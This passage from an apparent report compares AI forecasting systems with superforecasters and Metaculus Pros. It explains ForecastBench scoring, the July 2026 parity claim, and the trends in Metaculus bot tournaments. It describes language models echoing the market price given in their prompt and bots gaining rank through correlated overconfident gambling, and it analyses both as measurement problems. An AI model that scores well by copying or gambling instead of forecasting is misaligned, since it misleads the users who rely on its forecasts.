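Changing the scale moved the projected date of parity from March to May 2027, although the forecasts stayed the same. A straight line on the Brier scale becomes a curve on the index, so straight lines fitted to the two sets of scores reach the superforecasters' level at different times. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that progress was more linear on one scale than on the other.

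Index values from different dates are also hard to compare. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back:

| Market questions | April 9 | August 10–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
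| Average difficulty added back | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted Brier score | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

As harder questions resolved, the average rose and everyone's index fell. The ranking on any given day is still valid, because the same amount is added to every forecaster's score. But comparing the superforecasters' 80.3 from April with a model's score from August would be a mistake.

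### The July 2026 claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, generates search queries and smaller questions, gathers recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning.

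A one-sided test for a difference from the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. As with the twelve-model study, a high p-value doesn't prove equality. Cassi's result gives almost no sign of a difference, but the other three are also compatible with a modest human lead.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute considers these the better test of human-like skill because many involve one-off events, while forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up figures and calculating how often something has happened. By Dominus's figures for August, Cassi led by 76.6 to 75.6 on the index, a lead far too small to show that it was better. In adjusted Brier scores the lead was 0.0047, while the 95% interval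 around each side's score was more than 0.03 wide, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

On dataset questions, the evidence for the models is broader. AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard, which scores only these questions and lists entries before they qualify for the main one. Early rankings there may not last. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April. Still, the institute's analysis suggests that the preliminary rankings are fairly stable, and the increase from one entry above the superforecasters to 17 is hard to attribute to luck alone.

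The institute itself cautioned that the superforecasters' forecasts dated from 2024 and that the statistical link to them "grows less reliable over time". It added that more resolved questions could change the results, and that the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected more strongly. Its *Not So Fast*, published later that month, called the human benchmark a snapshot of people working largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. It also criticised the questions. "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?" counts as a market question, but the company considers it effectively a dataset question, unlike the unfamiliar geopolitical problems that clients bring.

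The age of the human benchmark is a weakness because the dataset scores depend on a chain of models, and because superforecasters may have improved since 2024, perhaps with help from AI. The superforecasters' older news is not the problem, since ForecastBench compares their forecasts with the market at the time they made them, and models' forecasts with the market at the time of theirs.

The superforecasters worked alone for only part of the nine days Karger and colleagues gave them. From about halfway through, they could see each other's forecasts and reasoning and discuss every question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, puts the average at around eight forecasters per question, whereas even the company's basic commissions normally get 16 or more, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. The July 2024 round probably understates what a well-organised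 team of superforecasters can do.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark favours humans because it compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This was a fair point about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

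The dispute over questions is about what the result is supposed to show. Parity on ForecastBench covers only short yes/no questions, half of them about data series. Good Judgment says it hasn't found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, but it concedes that the sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. It also cited Metaculus, whose professionals had led the bots "by a large margin". Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this lead had shrunk to almost nothing by the summer season.

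New human forecasts would settle more than further argument about the old ones. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November, after talking with the institute's staff, and still relied on the July announcement for ForecastBench.

### Copying the market price

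A model that sees a market price can repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. This was enough to make it the best model on market questions in October 2025, ahead of newer models.

Copying works because the prices are good. ForecastBench runs its own test models with and without the price, and Dominus found that they typically scored 51.5 on the index without it, barely better than always answering 50%. With it they scored 68.1. Repeating the price unchanged would have earned 70.93, so these models usually made it worse when they adjusted it. (Copying gets less than the 72.26 of the market itself because the price in the prompt is ten days old by the time forecasts are due.)

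The same calculation can be applied to every entry with enough resolved questions. Of these 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date, and none was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. That price is a demanding standard because it is newer than the one in the prompt, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries also scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

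Only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) stood out before the correction. Dominus argues that testing these two separately is fair because others had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but Cassi's system attracted attention because it had done well on many of the same questions, so its p-value is probably too low.

Agreement with the market doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree, and most outside teams don't publish what information their systems are given. The superforecasters could also see the market prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Whether a forecast adds information beyond the market price matters more than whether it was copied.

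*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a study by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, uses the log score to measure how much information forecasts add to the market price. The researchers predicted outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and a forecast together, and calculated how much the average log score improved. Across 25 rounds up to May 2026, forecasts from the benchmark's standard set of models improved it by about 0.001, with no upward trend. Forecasts from individual superforecasters improved it by about 0.09 on average in July 2024.

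The superforecasters had an advantage in this comparison. The study appears to use the market price from ten days before the deadline, so they could use ten days of later news. On 56 questions, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.087, against 0.131 for that price. Dominus used the due-date price on 57 questions and found 0.083 against 0.100, a lead less than half as large. The superforecasters still seem to have known something that the market price didn't reflect, though the evidence comes from one round. The standard models also don't represent the best AI systems. Outside teams' systems, many of which search for news, added about 0.004 on average, but almost nothing when their best round is excluded.

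In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested some of those stronger systems against a baseline that uses no language model. The baseline uses the market price for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions. On 400 questions from October and November 2025, its overall index was 69.9. Neither Cassi's entry at the time nor xAI's Grok 4.20 beat it by a significant margin.

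Murphy's own system led its rivals by 3.4 points. Most of that lead came from dataset questions, and its 2.3-point lead on market questions wasn't statistically significant. Its forecasts were also made in a backtest, while its rivals' were made live. Murphy filtered out search results that contained information from after the forecast date, but an audit found such information in 1.5% of the results that remained.

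## Metaculus bot tournaments: log scores on shared live questions

In Metaculus's tournaments, bots and people forecast the same questions at the same time, before anyone knows the answers. So nobody has to estimate how hard each question was, and later news can't leak into the forecasts. The series began as AI Benchmarking in the third quarter of 2024, and Metaculus renamed it FutureEval in early 2026.

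### How a season works

A bot is a program that researches a question, gets forecasts from one or more language models and submits the result automatically. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions between January and April. Outside developers competed for $50,000. Just over half of the questions had yes/no answers, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. The rest asked for a number, such as the average US gasoline price in April, or offered several possible answers.

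Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track record and clear reasoning, answered 99 of the 297 questions. Metaculus chose those 99 roughly at random from each week's bot questions. The Pros had three days per question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots could forecast only in the last 90 minutes of those three days, so the news available to them was at least as recent as the Pros'.

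Metaculus kept the Pros' forecasts private so that bots couldn't copy them. In the original design, Metaculus also collected the bots' forecasts before showing the crowd's forecast on its public site.

### Peer and head-to-head scores

Every score in these tournaments is a difference between log scores. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score on a question as

Peer score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ (ln p − ln pᵢ)

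Here p is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, pᵢ is the probability the i-th other forecaster gave to it, and N is the number of other forecasters. The formula is equivalent to 100 × (ln p − ln G), where G is the geometric mean of the others' probabilities. The scores of everyone who answered a question add up to zero.

On its main site, Metaculus averages the peer score over the whole time a question is open. The spot peer score uses only the forecast standing at one moment, which in the bot tournaments is when the question closes. The head-to-head score is a spot peer score with two participants:

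Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot's probability ÷ Pro's probability)

Suppose a bot forecasts 80% and a Pro forecasts 90%. If the event happens, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9), which is −11.8. If it doesn't, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1), which is +69.3, because it gave that outcome 20% and the Pro gave it 10%. The Pro loses nearly as much on one such miss as it gains from six wins. If events like this happened about 85% of the time, the Pro would win about 85% of the questions, but the two would be roughly tied overall.

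Similarly, in spring 2026 the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots' average score was only −1.25 because many of their wins were larger. If the Pros' wins had averaged 10 points, the bots' wins would have averaged about 14. Counting wins would have made the Pros look much further ahead, but it isn't a proper scoring rule, because a slightly overconfident forecaster can win most questions.

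On numeric questions, forecasters submit a probability distribution over a range of values. The log score is the logarithm of the distribution's density, or height, at the true value. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole range gives a density of 1, and concentrating it evenly on a tenth of the range gives about 10. Metaculus adds 0.01 to the density everywhere, so a forecaster who rules out the true value gets a very bad score but not an infinitely bad one. If the true value falls above or below the range, the score depends on the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome.

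Metaculus now lists the largest possible peer score as 691 on yes/no questions and 408 on numeric ones. The first figure follows from the formula and the platform's probability limits of 0.1% and 99.9%. The second is half of what the formula gives for the permitted densities of 0.01 to about 35, so Metaculus apparently halves numeric peer scores to keep them on a similar scale to yes/no scores.

### Choosing and combining the bots

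To form the bot team, Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros didn't answer and takes the top ten. Choosing them on the shared questions would favour bots that had been lucky on those questions, and that luck would then inflate the team's score against the Pros. In spring 2026, cassi and jonahSingerbot finished in the top ten across all the questions but not on those the Pros didn't answer, so laertes and nostreambot took their places.

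The ranking uses the sum of each bot's spot peer scores, because a bot that answers few questions can get a high average by luck. In spring, FutureSearch's bot would have placed in the top five by average score, but it answered only 51 questions and came 41st. An unanswered question counts as zero, the score of an average participant, so a good bot gains by answering as many as it can.

The team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts. On multiple-choice questions, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to add up to 100%. On numeric questions, it averages the distributions. It combines the Pros' forecasts in the same way.

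Adding bots to a team improves its score only if the new bots are good. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse. In summer 2026, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. The median of such a large group mostly reflects its mediocre members.

### From a clear Pro lead to near equality

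These are the bot team's average head-to-head scores against the Pros. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
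| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1, implied by p = 0.935 |

If the Pros gave the actual outcome of a yes/no question a 70% probability, a bot would score −20 by giving it 57% and −1.25 by giving it about 69%.

Metaculus also ran a bot tournament in autumn 2025, with 134 bots, but published no comparison with Pros. It lists only a survey of that season's bot makers and a post of their advice, and its later analyses skip from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026. The bots' largest improvement therefore falls in a gap of about six months with no measurements.

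The early scores are not fully comparable with the later ones. In the first season, Metaculus compared the Pros with the median of nine bots, and in the next, Metaculus used a "team" of one. Both seasons had only yes/no questions. As Wilson and Bash report, numeric and multiple-choice questions arrived in the first quarter of 2025. This probably accounts for much of the apparent decline that year, because the bots were worse at the new types:

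| Question type | Second quarter 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | 3.47 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |

The mix of questions can't explain the improvement in 2026, though. If the bots had kept their 2025 score on each question type and faced the spring 2026 mix, their average would have been about −18.7.

Better models partly explain this, but bot makers also learned to get more out of them. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which run one search and use the same prompt with different models. One of these won in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second of 96 in the following quarter. Metaculus concluded at the time that the choice of model mattered more than anything built around it. By spring 2026, its best simple bot came 18th of 173, behind systems with more elaborate research and forecasting steps.

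The summer result, published on December 1, 2026, is the closest yet, but the change since spring was far too small to be significant (p = 0.784). It is also less precise than the spring result. The interval implied by its p-value includes leads of up to about six points for either side. Averaging the two seasons gives an interval of about −4.4 to 2.9, which rules out a Pro lead as large as those of 2025 but not a small one.

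Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer ranking of individuals, down from nine in spring and all ten in the second quarter of 2025. Part of that decline may be luck, because the number of bots grew from 173 to 274 between spring and summer, and the best score in a larger field is more likely to be lucky. The team comparison is less sensitive to this kind of luck.

Bots have also done well against a wider field of people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, the platform's most popular tournament for humans, with the bot laertes in first. The season hadn't finished, and de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters bots, but the standings were public.

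### What about 100 questions can show

The Pros answer only about 100 questions a season, which is enough to detect a lead of 20 points but not one of two or three. The questions also have short horizons. Those in spring 2026 were due to resolve by May, so the results are weak evidence of how well bots forecast years ahead. Each question is open to bots for only an hour and a half, so the tournaments don't test how well bots revise a forecast over weeks of news.

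In spring, the bots led only on numeric questions, and that lead came from fewer than 30 questions. The format of numeric questions can also help bots, because they submit distributions through software while people shape theirs on a screen. If the answer must be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, a bot can put all its probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers and get a higher density without knowing anything more. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* also announced that bots could put at most 20% in any one step of a numeric distribution, down from 59%, to match the limit for people.

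Peer scores also depend on who else takes part. Suppose a bot forecasts 80%, two others forecast 70% and 60%, and the event happens. The first bot's peer score is 21. If a fourth bot joins with a forecast of 10%, that score rises to 83, although the first bot's forecast is no better. When strong bots join, the scores of existing bots tend to fall. Metaculus's simple GPT-4o bot came 4th of 55 in the first season and 82nd of 96 in the fourth, largely because newer models had entered. Peer scores from different seasons are therefore not directly comparable. Head-to-head scores don't change when other bots join, but they depend on the Pros, who may have improved. Metaculus suggested in 2025 that practice as a team and better AI tools had helped them.

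### Gambling for rank

Each entrant's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of its total peer score, and entrants with negative totals receive nothing. Metaculus calls this rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. When questions are related, an entrant can improve its chance of winning by gambling instead of forecasting honestly.

Suppose ten questions all resolve yes if one candidate wins an election, and the candidate has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster predicts 50% on all ten and has a log loss of 0.693 whatever happens. A gambler who predicts 90% on all ten has a log loss of 0.105 if the candidate wins and 2.303 if not, for an expected loss of 1.204. That is much worse than the honest forecaster's loss, but if everyone else is honest, the gambler ranks first half the time. If these were the only questions, the gambler would take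 the entire prize pool when the candidate wins, because everyone else would have a slightly negative total.

Paleka and colleagues show the same effect with coins that are either all biased towards heads or all biased towards tails, with both cases equally likely. Over many tosses, a forecaster who honestly says 50% nearly always loses to whoever guessed the direction of the bias. They also quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". It is unclear whether language models gamble like this, but a bot can benefit from the same effect without intending to. If many bots are overconfident in different directions, one will probably be right by luck, and its score will overstate its skill.

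In a real tournament, hundreds of other questions dilute the effect, but winning margins can be small. If the other bots all forecast 50%, the successful gambler would gain about 590 points on the ten questions. In spring 2026, the winner scored 5,442 points, only 149 more than the runner-up. Metaculus therefore gives less weight to some questions that are likely to resolve together. If each of the ten questions were weighted at one tenth, the gain would fall to about 59 points.

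Choosing the bot team on separate questions removes most of this luck from the comparison with the Pros, but not all of it. Both sets of questions come from the same weekly lists, so one election could affect questions in each. A bot that gambled on the result and was right could earn a place on the team and then benefit from the same guess against the Pros. On yes/no questions, though, using the median limits how far one bot can move the team's forecast.
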